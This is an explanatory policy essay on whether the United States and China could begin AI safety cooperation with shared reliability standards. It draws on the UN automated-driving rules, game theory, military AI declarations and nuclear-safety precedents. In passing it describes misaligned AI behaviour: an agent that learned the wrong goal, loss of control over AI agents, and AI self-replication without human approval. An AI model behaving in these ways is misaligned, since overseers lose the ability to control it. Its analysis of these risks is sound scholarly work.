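# Technical reliability standards as a starting point for AI safety cooperation between rival states

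## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Technical reliability standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published specifications for testing whether an AI system does its job consistently. Some researchers and officials propose that rival states, above all the United States and China, begin to cooperate on AI safety by agreeing on such standards. They argue that two governments can work together on technical questions, such as how often a driving system misses a pedestrian, even if they disagree about what AI is for and who should hold the most powerful systems.

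Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made an early version of the proposal. In a policy brief on AI and great-power stability, they argued that rivalry with China and Russia left room for selective engagement on shared concerns. A shorter CSET article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, proposes starting with common definitions, then moving to joint projects on subjects such as standards for checking autonomous vehicles, then to shared test methods, and finally to talks between militaries. More recently, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) proposed a different limit, under which the two countries would discuss how to look for dangers but keep their findings to themselves. They might compare ways of organising a red team, a group that attacks a model's safeguards to expose weaknesses,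 without revealing which attacks work.

### A shared test and a closed market

Rules for automated cars are a working example. In June 2026 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which has members well beyond Europe, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that a system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also record safety data on board and keep reporting on performance once the cars are on the road.

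The United States and China both supported the rules and helped write them. UNECE records show that they led the working group with Canada, the European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom. At a drafting session in January, the American delegate said her country was proud of the work, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Chinese delegate described a national regulation that China was basing on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

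By the time of the vote, the American market was largely closed to Chinese driving software. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that since 17 March 2026, vehicles on sale in the United States may not contain new connectivity or automated-driving software from Chinese or Russian entities unless the manufacturer has an authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that a foreign adversary could use such software to collect data about drivers and manipulate cars remotely. In July, Kong's *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (2026) reported that China would require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous monitoring and remote management. Chinese regulators therefore require, for safety, a kind of remote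 access that American regulators fear in Chinese hands. In December, Vimal's *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (2026) reported a bipartisan agreement on legislation that would extend the American prohibitions to vehicles, in phases from January 2027.

The two governments therefore agree on how to test whether a car drives safely but disagree about whose software may drive it. They reached the agreement on testing despite their dispute over the market, and it did not visibly soften that dispute.

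A missile early-warning system would be a harder case. Two nuclear powers might agree on how to test whether such a system mistakes sunlight on clouds for a launch, but still disagree about whether AI should have any part in a decision to fire. Neither would need to let the other examine its system, though each would then have to trust the other's test results.

### Reliability, robustness and what lies outside them

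Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions and for a stated time. Robustness is how well it keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change, by accident or by attack. A driving system that brakes for pedestrians on all but one of ten thousand approaches in dry daylight is reliable in those conditions. If it starts to miss pedestrians in fog, or misreads a road sign that someone has put tape on, it lacks robustness.

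Unreliability alone can be deadly. In 1991 a timing error in the software of an American Patriot missile battery caused it to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts these among the incidents that drove decades of investment in testing. It also explains why the old methods do not carry over to neural networks. Engineers can trace the explicit rules of conventional software, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, and inspecting its code does not reveal what it will do.

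Security is protection against people who want to spy through a system, steal from it or take it over. It overlaps with robustness when an attacker works through the system's inputs, as with the tape on the sign. But a robust system can still be insecure. Software that drives flawlessly might still send records of its passengers' movements abroad, so a good result under the UN rules would not resolve the American objection.

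Alignment concerns whether a system pursues what its makers intend. CNAS describes an experiment with an agent trained to run obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent reached it every time. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and no test on the original courses could have revealed this. Making a system more capable does not fix this kind of fault, because a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets only gets better at finding them.

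Control of use concerns who may use a system and for what. A system can be entirely reliable and still do harm. CSET's article cites the Chinese government's use of face recognition to target Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. If such a system picked out Uighur faces with very few errors, in any light and from any angle, it would be reliable, robust and aligned with its owner's intentions. It would score well on a reliability test, and every gain in accuracy would make the persecution more efficient.

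*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States. It defines a specification as a specific definition of the behaviour somebody wants from a system. Verification asks whether the system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation asks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). Assurance is the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and it includes both verification and validation.

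Rivals can share methods of verification without wanting the same systems. Validation is harder to share because it requires deciding whose needs a system should meet. This is easier for cars because people widely agree on what good driving looks like. But people use general-purpose models for anything from writing code to giving advice, so there is no single task that defines what counts as a failure. Success with cars is therefore weaker evidence about these models than it may first appear.

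### Low politics and high politics

The idea that technical questions divide states less than questions of power predates AI. Scholars of international relations call technical and economic matters "low politics" and matters that touch a state's security, survival or standing "high politics". For this distinction they usually cite Stanley Hoffmann's *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), an essay on why the states of Western Europe had not merged. Hoffmann wrote of "welfare politics" where later readers say "low politics", but he drew much the same distinction.

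Hoffmann was arguing against Jean Monnet, an architect of European integration, and his followers, who expected joint management of tariffs and farming to draw governments step by step into political union. Hoffmann thought this method worked well only in the economic field where it began. A government will risk an occasional loss on an economic question because it expects to come out ahead over many bargains. It will not take that risk on a vital question, because no gain in farm prices makes up for a loss of security and "nobody wants to be fooled". Monnet's method also assumed that sovereignty could be eaten leaf by leaf, like an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments would notice what was happening and grow more watchful as they lost more sovereignty.

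Hoffmann warned in the same essay that when states quarrel over high politics, the quarrel can spread to welfare issues on which they had been making progress. This is an objection to the AI proposal, because it means that governments can politicise a technical issue. Car software looked like an engineering matter until American officials began to treat it as a route for espionage and sabotage. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, explained the 2025 rule by saying that cars "aren't just steel on wheels – they're computers".

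*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that precautions that seem sufficient while nobody regards a technology as sensitive may not be enough later. Its examples are nuclear research before governments made it a security matter and AI in the early 2000s.

Supporters of the proposal can reasonably answer that a test is narrower than the technology it applies to. AI as a whole may have become high politics while the method for measuring a braking failure has not, and the UN vote took place with the American ban already in force. But supporters have to show this for each test, because few governments would call a test for whether a model can help design a weapon low politics.

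### Standards, coordination and collaboration

A technical standard is a published specification of terms, tests or requirements. It is usually voluntary and binds only when a law or contract adopts it. The UN driving rules are closer to law than most standards. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists a UN regulation for approving vehicles, under a 1958 agreement, and a global technical regulation, under a separate 1998 agreement. China's national regulation draws on the global technical regulation and adds to it, which shows how an international document gains legal force within a country.

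A shared text can also leave much open. The co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the driving rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Much of what the governments agreed on, then, was the evidence a manufacturer must produce.

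Writing standards is one of several forms of cooperation, and these carry different risks. Bucknall and colleagues divide *cooperation* into *coordination* and *collaboration*. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared aims for AI without setting up any joint work. In collaboration, parties pursue a shared goal jointly, as when the American and British AI safety institutes tested a model together. The driving rules combine the two, since delegates drafted the text jointly but each government applies it to cars in its own territory. The difference matters to rivals because joint testing may require one side to open its systems to the other, whereas two governments can adopt the same test and each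 run it privately.

Bucknall and colleagues also note that a protocol mostly codifies what the parties already know, so it need not reveal anything new to a rival. But for the same reason it is not pure research, and they expect it could become more politicised than the other kinds of technical work they consider.

### The argument in five premises

The case for starting with reliability standards is a chain of claims, and people who reject it are often rejecting different links. It can be set out like this:

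1. Each state gains if its rival's AI is more reliable. A false alarm in one country's warning system endangers the other country too, and neither can remove that danger alone.

2. The help does not strengthen the rival. Safety work can produce *capability spillover*, extra performance or military usefulness that comes as a side effect. Governments also watch *relative gains*, what they gain compared with the rival as opposed to what they gain in themselves. Imbrie and Kania conceded at the outset that cooperation on reliability might let competitors field military AI sooner.

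3. The two sides can agree on the technical content without settling their disputes over values. One obstacle is the word "safety" itself: CSET's article notes that the Chinese approach takes in effects on social stability as well as technical reliability.

4. Forums exist in which rivals can agree. Candidates include SC 42, the joint subcommittee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC that writes international AI standards. There are also *track I* talks, between governments, and *track II* talks, between experts who do not represent their governments. Track 1.5 mixes officials and outside experts.

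5. Agreement survives political conflict, or leads to more agreement. The spread of cooperation from a technical field to politically harder ones is *political spillover*, the process Monnet counted on and Hoffmann doubted.

Supporters often use an analogy from aviation to argue that cooperation would not strengthen the rival. Casper and Mindermann and *America and China Can Make AI Safer* both point out that Boeing and Airbus compete for orders and still share safety standards. The analogy shows that commercial competitors can share safety standards, but it is much less informative about military rivals, because the two manufacturers come from allied countries that do not expect to face each other's aircraft in a war.

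Different conclusions require different parts of the argument to hold. The modest conclusion is that shared reliability standards are useful in themselves because they prevent some accidents and false alarms. This requires a real gain from the rival's reliability, and help that does not strengthen the rival enough to cancel that gain. It also requires technical content that both sides can accept and somewhere to negotiate it, but not political spillover. The cooperation needs only a little durability, since two governments that publish a test method can each keep using it at home after they stop speaking, though a joint laboratory would be harder to keep running.

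In the ambitious version of the proposal, reliability standards are a first step towards wider agreement. The next step might be an incident channel, an agreed line through which two governments warn each other of serious AI failures or attacks, and later steps might include limits on military systems. CSET's article is an example, with its path from shared definitions to talks between militaries. This version depends on political spillover, the claim Hoffmann attacked most directly. He compared integration to swimmers whose skill carries them quickly from the shore into the deepest, stormiest water when they are already tired. Governments also have little reason to keep sending their best engineers to meetings on a subject from which they expect nothing. This weakens the defence that regular meetings would build trust even if the standards themselves did little.

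*America and China Can Make AI Safer* is closer to the modest version. It calls for a narrow conversation on global AI risks, separate from the ups and downs of the wider relationship. That separation would help technical work survive a crisis, but it is hard to reconcile with the ambitious version, because the more the talks are shielded from the political relationship, the harder it is to see how they would improve it.

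## Whether a state gains when its rival's AI is more reliable

The argument starts from the claim that a state is safer when its rival's AI fails less often. This is plainly true for some systems. During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) counts these false alarms among the times when humanity came close to nuclear war. But the claim is plainly false for other systems, such as missiles aimed at the state, which threaten it more when they work better.

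### How a failure in one country harms another

A failing system can cross a border. Imbrie and Kania cited reports that Russia planned to deploy Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that navigates autonomously, by 2027. A commentary in Defense One (2020) described a hypothetical case in which such a drone strays into another state's waters.

The other state then has to decide what the intrusion means, a problem Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre examined in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). If an autonomous vessel fires on a patrol, the patrol's government cannot easily tell whether political leaders ordered the attack or a software error caused it. As CSET observes, militaries tend to assume the worst about one another's intentions, so a truthful claim of malfunction may convince nobody. Horowitz and Scharre added that human crews can follow a loose order such as "defend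 our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while the machines of 2021 could not. Language models have narrowed that difference, but they have not made it easier for another state to tell why a machine acted as it did.

A failure can also discredit a technology in countries that had no part in the failure. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power, although their own reactors had different designs. Makers of driverless cars have a similar reason to fear a competitor's crash. But they may also win the competitor's customers, so protecting a technology's reputation is a weaker shared interest than avoiding a war.

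Finally, a rival's carelessness can lead a state to take less care itself. Horowitz and Scharre worried about a "race to the bottom" in which countries skip testing military AI because they fear that others will deploy first, though they thought the phrase "arms race" overblown. They suggested that similar pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War.

### What officials and analysts now call shared risks

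Recent statements put less weight on malfunction. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University separates competition over chips, computing power and models from risks that both countries face: AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents. Zhou Bo, from the same Tsinghua centre, argues that uncertainty about AI's harms itself heightens fear, and favours a line of communication for AI crises. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American analysts Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman also discuss cyber and biological dangers as shared concerns.

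Most of these risks are not failures of reliability. A model that helps a criminal write an attack is doing what its user asked, and a more reliable model would help the criminal more. Loss of control is a failure, but it is closer to misalignment than to the faults measured by ordinary reliability tests. The two countries may therefore share a strong interest in AI safety but a weaker one in making each other's AI more reliable.

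Some officials also see value in a rival's weaknesses. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation" because it shows the United States where China is heading, where it succeeds and where it fails. She asked whether Washington wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A government that hopes to exploit faults in its rival's systems has a reason not to help fix them.

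### A model of when reliability helps

A small model shows when each attitude makes sense. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *q* be the chance that a rival's system fails, *D* the damage that a failure does to the state, and *M* the harm the state suffers when the system works as the rival wants. The state's expected loss is

*L* = *qD* + (1 − *q*)*M*.

Rearranging the same expression gives *L* = *M* + *q*(*D* − *M*), so a lower chance of failure reduces the loss if *D* is larger than *M* and increases it if *M* is larger. The loss increases in the second case because each time the rival avoids a failure, the system does its intended harm instead.

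| Rival's system | *D* | *M* | Loss at *q* = 0.10 | Loss at *q* = 0.05 | Loss at *q* = 0.05 with twice as many systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous mainly when it fails | 100 | 10 | 19 | 14.5 | 29 |
| Dangerous mainly when it works | 5 | 40 | 36.5 | 38.25 | 76.5 |

The last column matters because militaries buy more of what works. For the system that is dangerous mainly when it fails, halving the failure rate cuts the state's loss from 19 units to 14.5, but if the rival then deploys twice as many, the loss rises to 29. An increase in deployment of about 31 per cent would cancel the gain (19 ÷ 14.5 ≈ 1.31). Even perfect reliability would not offset a doubling in deployment, since two systems that never fail would still cause a loss of 10 units each, or 20 in total. Imbrie and Kania's worry that cooperation could speed up a competitor's deployment is therefore serious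 even where the state would prefer each system to be more reliable.

No government knows these quantities precisely. Horowitz and Scharre described the same trade-off without algebra. They wrote that successful testing standards could make an adversary's systems more effective, and that governments would have to weigh this against the danger from accident-prone systems. They did not say which danger was greater, and no single answer applies to all AI.

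### Four kinds of system

Early warning is the most favourable case. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so the harm from a failure (*D*) is enormous. A state that plans no attack loses almost nothing (*M*) when its rival's system correctly reports that none is under way. A state that wanted to keep the option of a surprise attack would put *M* higher.

But a false alarm from a warning system endangers both countries, while a missed attack harms mainly the country under attack. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the system reports a launch, though it will then miss more real ones. The rival has every reason to reject that change, so the shared interest is in methods that reduce false alarms without adding misses.

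AI makes such methods harder to test. Horowitz and Scharre note that machine learning generally needs large data sets, which may not exist for rare events such as a nuclear attack. They also warn of automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If officers stop questioning a system because it has become more reliable, the few false alarms that remain could do more damage (in the model, *D* would rise as *q* fell).

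Whether a state gains from its rival having more reliable targeting drones depends on the political situation. In wartime, a rival's drone that reliably finds its targets kills the state's soldiers, so *M* is usually greater than *D* and better reliability hurts the state. Exceptions include a drone whose errors would hit the state's civilians. In a tense peace, the same drone may be patrolling a disputed sea under orders not to fire. It does little harm if it follows those orders, but if it shoots by mistake, it might start a war. Rivals could therefore share an interest in how dependably armed drones hold their fire, even if they don't share an interest in how accurately the drones hit their targets.

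For civilian vehicles, both numbers are small by military standards. A Chinese car that brakes badly in Chengdu mainly endangers people in Chengdu. American officials dealt with *M* by closing their market to Chinese driving software, and could then agree on how to measure *q*. This helps explain why the UN driving rules were possible.

General-purpose models have no single *D* or *M*. An improvement that stops a model from making mistakes in a hospital's software may also stop it from making mistakes in an attack on a power grid. The case for shared work is stronger for narrow dangers that no government wants. For example, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share techniques that reliably reduce the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval, if those techniques lowered global risk and revealed nothing sensitive.

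### When a common test changes behaviour

The model treats the rival's choices as fixed, but each state reacts to the other. Suppose two states are deciding whether to test a new weapon thoroughly or rush it into service. Each scores 3 if both test and 1 if both rush. A state that tests while its rival rushes scores 0.

The outcome depends on what a state gains by rushing alone. If rushing alone scores 4, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and both score 1. If rushing alone scores only 2, perhaps because an untested weapon gives little advantage, each state does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is testing or rushing. This is an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, which McAdams classes as a coordination game in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*.

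The race to the bottom that Horowitz and Scharre describe looks more like an assurance game in peacetime, because it is driven by each state's fear that others will deploy first. Credible evidence that the rival tests its systems could reduce that fear. In or just before a war, when Horowitz and Scharre expect the pressure to be strongest, the advantage of rushing may be large enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. A state that saw evidence of its rival's caution would then learn only that it could gain a lead by rushing.

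*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the importance of rivals' behaviour. Participants' measured attitudes to risk explained little about who chose unsafe development. Competition, early momentum and responses to rivals mattered more, and participants continued to make unsafe choices even when these carried a substantial private risk. A defence ministry with test ranges and auditors may behave differently from participants in a stylised game. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of risky technology races, finds that the degree of hostility also matters. When competitors are only moderately adversarial, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

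A common test standard helps when both sides already want to test, because it gives them a shared way to describe their testing. It changes little by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, since a state can endorse the test and secretly skip it.

### Agreement on a standard and disagreement over which one

States that all want a common standard may still disagree about which one. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light*, describes this as a mixed-motive coordination game, in which both players benefit from agreeing but prefer different agreements. For example, a driving test with demanding trials in darkness would suit manufacturers that use laser sensors better than those that rely on cameras. Each government might prefer any common test to none, but still push for the one its own industry could pass cheaply.

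Stephen Krasner studied such fights in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). States had little conflict over the radio spectrum before the 1970s, or over telecommunications before the 1980s, because they mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone. New technologies then changed what states wanted and how much power they had, and both fields became contentious. Krasner describes these disputes as choices among points on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of arrangements in which no state can do better without another doing worse. The point states chose depended more on their relative bargaining power than on how well the institutions were designed.

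Krasner thought that all parties would have been worse off without the rules, even though power influenced them. But in radio broadcasting and satellite observation, where states disagreed on basic principles and power was very unequal, no regime developed and the stronger states did as they pleased. This suggests that calling an AI standard technical will not prevent states from fighting over it. Such a fight may even be a sign that the standard matters, because governments have little reason to fight over a text that imposes no burden on any of them.

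### Relative gains

Even a state that benefits from a standard may reject it if its rival benefits more. Joseph Grieco argued this in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), against scholars who thought institutions could help self-interested states cooperate. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco wrote that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit cooperation if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. The state's security depends on its capabilities relative to those of other states, and a partner may later become an enemy.

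One can write Grieco's claim as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap. In the earlier example, the state gained 4.5 from a more reliable rival system. If the rival gained 10, the gap would be 5.5, and the state would reject the arrangement if *k* were above about 0.82. A state that did not care about the gap (*k* = 0) would accept it.

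The dispute is partly about what determines *k*. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a formal model to argue that states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face and need not be a fixed preference. On this view, a government should worry less about a gap that its rival cannot use against it. For example, it should worry less about a rival's advantage in certifying delivery vans, which is hard to use in a war, than about an advantage in certifying targeting software, which could be decisive.

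Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. This favours a forum such as UNECE, where many countries needed common vehicle rules, over a bilateral deal on military systems. But the United States and China may watch each other so closely that they treat even a meeting of fifty countries as a contest between the two of them.

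### What states have declared about military AI

Several declarations partly show what governments will endorse. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Its endorsers agreed that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be rigorously tested for those uses throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, states should check that critical safety features have not degraded. States should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

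Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023 that 45 countries had joined and that China had not. *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*, in Asia Business Daily, reported that Russia was also absent. By October 2024, close to 60 countries had joined (DefenseScoop, 2024).

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed its first document, but their support then fell away, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Eighty-five states attended the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 signed its declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, and the list of signatories in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*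 (2026) later reached 45.

| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Close to 60 by October 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The A Coruña document is the most specific REAIM text on how to put the principles into practice. Its endorsing states call for making testing, evaluation, validation and verification part of military doctrine and procurement, and for limiting each system to the uses for which its owner has tested it (REAIM, 2026). They also support research on robustness and acknowledge that AI's capabilities may advance faster than the methods for assuring them.

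Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays an analysis of the two refusals by Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter. Jin attributes the American decision to a wish to protect a technological lead and to avoid writing standards with countries such as China. Jin says China found "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would entrench Western dominance. Jin adds that both countries feared an adversary might break the rules undetected, and calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. This is one Chinese journalist's interpretation, and the two governments may not share it. But the motives Jin describes concern power, freedom of action and trust rather than opposition to testing, and a better test procedure would not resolve them.

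The endorsements also don't prove that governments value their rivals' reliability. The testing provisions apply to each state's own systems, which any army has reason to test for the sake of its own soldiers. REAIM's provisions on confidence-building come closer to the shared-interest argument. They invite states, where national security permits, to exchange their methods of risk assessment and to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

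Multilateral agreement has been hardest to reach on nuclear weapons, where the shared interest is greatest. The A Coruña document omitted an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. In 2025, RSIS notes, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed with each other in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government supported the resolution.

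## Whether safety help can be given without strengthening the rival

A *permissive action link* is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working unless somebody enters the right code. It guards against a rogue officer, a thief or an ally acting alone. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all current and future US nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands. The order covered both American and allied forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). In the early 1960s the United States shared the locks' basic designs with the Soviet Union.

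The lock is an unusually good example for the argument that states should help a rival with safety. It does not increase a weapon's range, accuracy or explosive power, and it prevents an officer without the code from firing even if the order is genuine. Both governments also stood to benefit, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that neither wanted. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the sharing to this common interest and to the simplicity of the early locks, which Americans could explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

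### Simple devices and complex ones

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) asks why the United States helped the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy, keep its nuclear weapons secure but withheld similar help from China and Pakistan, although it had reasons to want their weapons secured too. The degree of hostility cannot explain the difference, which Ding attributes to the technology and what it takes to transfer it.

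An engineer can explain a simple device, such as an early permissive action link, in a short paper that lets the reader build one. A complex device depends on know-how that is hard to write down. People acquire it by working closely together, and that contact exposes secrets. Engineers built later permissive action links deep into the warhead, so anyone explaining how to fit one would have to discuss how warheads work, and the listeners might have to reveal something about their own.

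*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, puts more weight on relationships. American and Soviet specialists had dealt with one another before. The lack of such a history hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. The commentary also describes a fear among American policymakers, unrelated to secrets, that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had firmer control over them, and that the harm from this extra readiness would outweigh the benefit of the lock.

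These explanations are compatible, and there are too few cases to tell how much each contributed. The worry about readiness is the most awkward for the AI proposal because it would apply even to a device so simple that explaining it revealed no secrets.

### Reactors, regulators and submarines

In civil nuclear power, the United States gave China complex safety help over decades. Yanliang Pan gives a favourable account of it in *The Foreign Service Journal*. In 1981 the United States began helping China build its civil nuclear safety regulation almost from scratch. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and American national laboratories. They later rose to senior posts in China and applied American practices there.

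The United States gained a lot in return. China had been making nuclear sales to countries outside international inspection, and American officials made nuclear trade conditional on China's commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons. China later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ended those sales. Contact between scientists also gave the United States intelligence. The Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. What they learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely. As Ding's theory predicts, close contact exposed secrets, in this case China's.

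In 2006 the US government endorsed the sale of Westinghouse's new AP1000 reactor design to China, including a transfer of the technology. The American manufacturer had failed to sell the design elsewhere, and China became the first country to build it. Pan notes that the experience informed the construction of two AP1000s in the US state of Georgia, which were finished in 2024. China now operates more AP1000s than any other country, including the United States.

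Ford (2019), in *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, drew much harsher conclusions from the same relationship. In this speech Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, defended the severe limits on nuclear exports to China that Washington had introduced in October 2018. Ford said the Chinese nuclear industry combined lawful purchases with theft. American prosecutors had indicted Chinese military hackers in 2014 for breaking into Westinghouse's systems, where, Ford said, they took design specifications for the AP1000. In 2016 prosecutors indicted the state-owned China General Nuclear Power over a conspiracy to steal nuclear technology, and one of its employees pleaded guilty.

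Ford's other main charge was that China was diverting technology to its armed forces. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state seeks military uses for any technology within its jurisdiction, and Ford said reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers were a particular focus. According to the speech, published Chinese research showed that designers of maritime reactors were using American and other Western technology.

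Pan does not deny any of this, and accepts that theft and military diversion were real problems. Pan and Ford mainly disagree about whether the American gains outweighed the harm. On safety, Pan credits the cooperation with making Chinese power stations safer, whereas Ford argued that China had expanded its industry faster than its regulators could follow, so that they acted more like construction managers than safety inspectors. If Ford is right, China adopted American reactor technology more readily than American safety practices.

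Most of Ford's complaints concern reactor designs and engineering software, and hardly any concern training in plant inspection. This is modest evidence that a regulator's methods are safer to share than the technology they regulate. But the United States did not share the two separately, since China's commitments on safety and weapons opened the way to reactor sales. The two also overlap, because a program that simulates a reactor core can help an analyst show that a power station is safe or help a navy design a propulsion reactor. Ford accused a Chinese shipbuilder of repurposing Western nuclear software in this way.

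According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit, rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security too, although experts still met in July 2026 at a centre the two countries had opened together outside Beijing.

### Four risks of joint work on AI safety

For AI, Bucknall and colleagues divide the danger of helping a rival into four risks:

- Joint safety work may advance the frontier of AI capabilities for everyone, including capabilities that are dangerous.
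- It may advance the rival in particular, by giving it results, knowledge or resources that the leading state already has.
- It may expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- A partner may use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a back door in software that both sides will run.

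They then rate four areas of technical work against these risks.

| Area of work | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
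| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

"Verification" here means any technical procedure for confirming a claim about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and not only the engineer's check that a system meets its specification. Confirming a claim rarely makes a model better, and the parties can limit the check to facts they have agreed to disclose. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The larger risks come from building the verification tools. Hardware checks may require each side to describe its chips, and a partner could plant a flaw in the tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and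 paying outsiders to find flaws.

Infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software for safety research, gets worse ratings because it has so many uses. A partner could use a computing cluster built for safety experiments to train a dangerous model. But ratings vary within the category, and general software for running tests carries less risk than a shared cluster.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing that can improve the model in ordinary use. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests can also help a government develop a model with a dangerous skill by letting it measure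 its progress.

Protocols, the category that includes technical standards, have the lowest rating on every risk, because they mostly record shared knowledge and don't give access to anyone's model. Bucknall and colleagues recommend wording protocols in terms of outcomes where possible. For example, a rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian in fog does not tell a manufacturer how to build one that does.

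Bucknall and colleagues fear that work on protocols may become politicised. This could be useful, because technical work might lead to political agreement, but it could also let governments take over the process and degrade the science. The work least likely to leak technology is also the most likely to become politicised, so a state choosing where to cooperate with a rival faces a trade-off.

These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to weigh them against the benefits of cooperation. A reliability standard also doesn't fit the protocol category as neatly as the table implies. A standard that only lists what a developer must document is a protocol, but one that includes a set of test images and a passing score is partly an evaluation, and engineers will work to raise that score. Bucknall and colleagues think this could help if the test is about safety,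 but a system that scores better on robustness may also be a better weapon.

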